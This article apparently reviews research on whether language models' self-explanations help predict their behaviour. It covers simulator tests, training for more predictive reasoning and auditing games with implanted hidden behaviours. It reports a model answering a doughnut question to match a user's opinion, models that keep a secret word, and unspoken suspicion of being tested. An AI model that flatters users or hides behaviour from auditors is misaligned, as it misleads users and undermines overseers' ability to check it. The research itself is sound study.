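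Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that varied behaviour requires more training data. A model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any special information about itself, and one kind of hint is much easier to learn about than thousands of different conversations.

The test also has a problem, because training changes a model while the correct answers still describe the model as it was before training. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. This version predicted the effects of edits no better, so the changes in behaviour probably weren't what had limited the models' accuracy.

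The source of the information in an explanation may matter little to someone who wants to predict a model. A model's privileged access to its own internal states would matter more for questions that observers can't answer from its behaviour, such as whether it has detected that it is being tested.

### Training models to write more predictive explanations

Hase and Potts tried to make self-explanations more useful by training models on the simulation test. A simulator read a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question and predicted the model's answer to a related one. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. They then trained the model to produce reasoning like the successful versions and to avoid the unsuccessful ones.

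This worked very well with planted hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The related question was the same one without the hint. On logic problems, the simulator detected 87 percent of hint-driven answers, up from 12 percent, and wrongly attributed the answer to the hint in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. Asking models to reason more openly, without training them, helped much less.

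When the related questions were more varied, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning, rather than from the reasoning becoming more informative. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other.

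One of Hase and Potts's examples suggests why the gains were so uneven. A user asked whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought she wasn't. The trained model wrote that it would normally answer yes, but would answer no to match her opinion. The simulator could learn from this how the model would answer without the hint. If the statement is true, it is useful to anyone checking for flattery. But it answers one test question and doesn't help much with others, such as what the model would answer if she had eaten half the doughnut.

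The improvement also carried over poorly to hints against an answer. On Hase and Potts's 100-point score, which combines detections and false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. Training on planted hints didn't transfer to the wider range of questions, or vice versa.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 explanations produced by CHIVE, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 34,000. The resulting self-explanations helped weak simulators predict the models but made strong ones less accurate. The self-explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A weak simulator may still gain from them because its own guesses are even less reliable, but a strong simulator often has a better idea already, and a confident explanation can lead it to abandon the right answer. A developer who tested these explanations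 only with weak simulators would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

### Finding behaviour that researchers have implanted

Activation-reading tools have a better record in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then test whether an investigating agent can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a set of such models for *AuditBench* and found that some tools helped the agent, but others that did well when tested alone did not. To benefit from a tool, the agent has to decide when to use it, recognise what matters in its output and follow up on it, and a test of the tool alone may skip all three steps.

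Success with implanted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. When researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an agent can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this strategy fails with natural behaviour, because the cause is usually something in the prompt. In the randomNum case, a tool that showed "max" and "min" among Gemma's active concepts would only repeat two words the agent could already see. The agent would still need to know that these words, and not something else in the script, had caused the mistake.

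Tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, but language models can sometimes guess the causes without them. The developers of the natural-language autoencoder describe four cases in which it pointed to the cause of a puzzling behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours, without the tool's output, to two Claude models whose training had ended before the cases were published. In every case, each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

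An investigator can often choose between such guesses by editing the prompt and watching what changes, as CHIVE does, which is more direct than asking a tool to predict the result. Editing doesn't work when no edit can isolate the suspected cause, for example when the question is whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its answer. Developers already use activation-reading tools for questions like this, where they have no independent way to check the tools' output.
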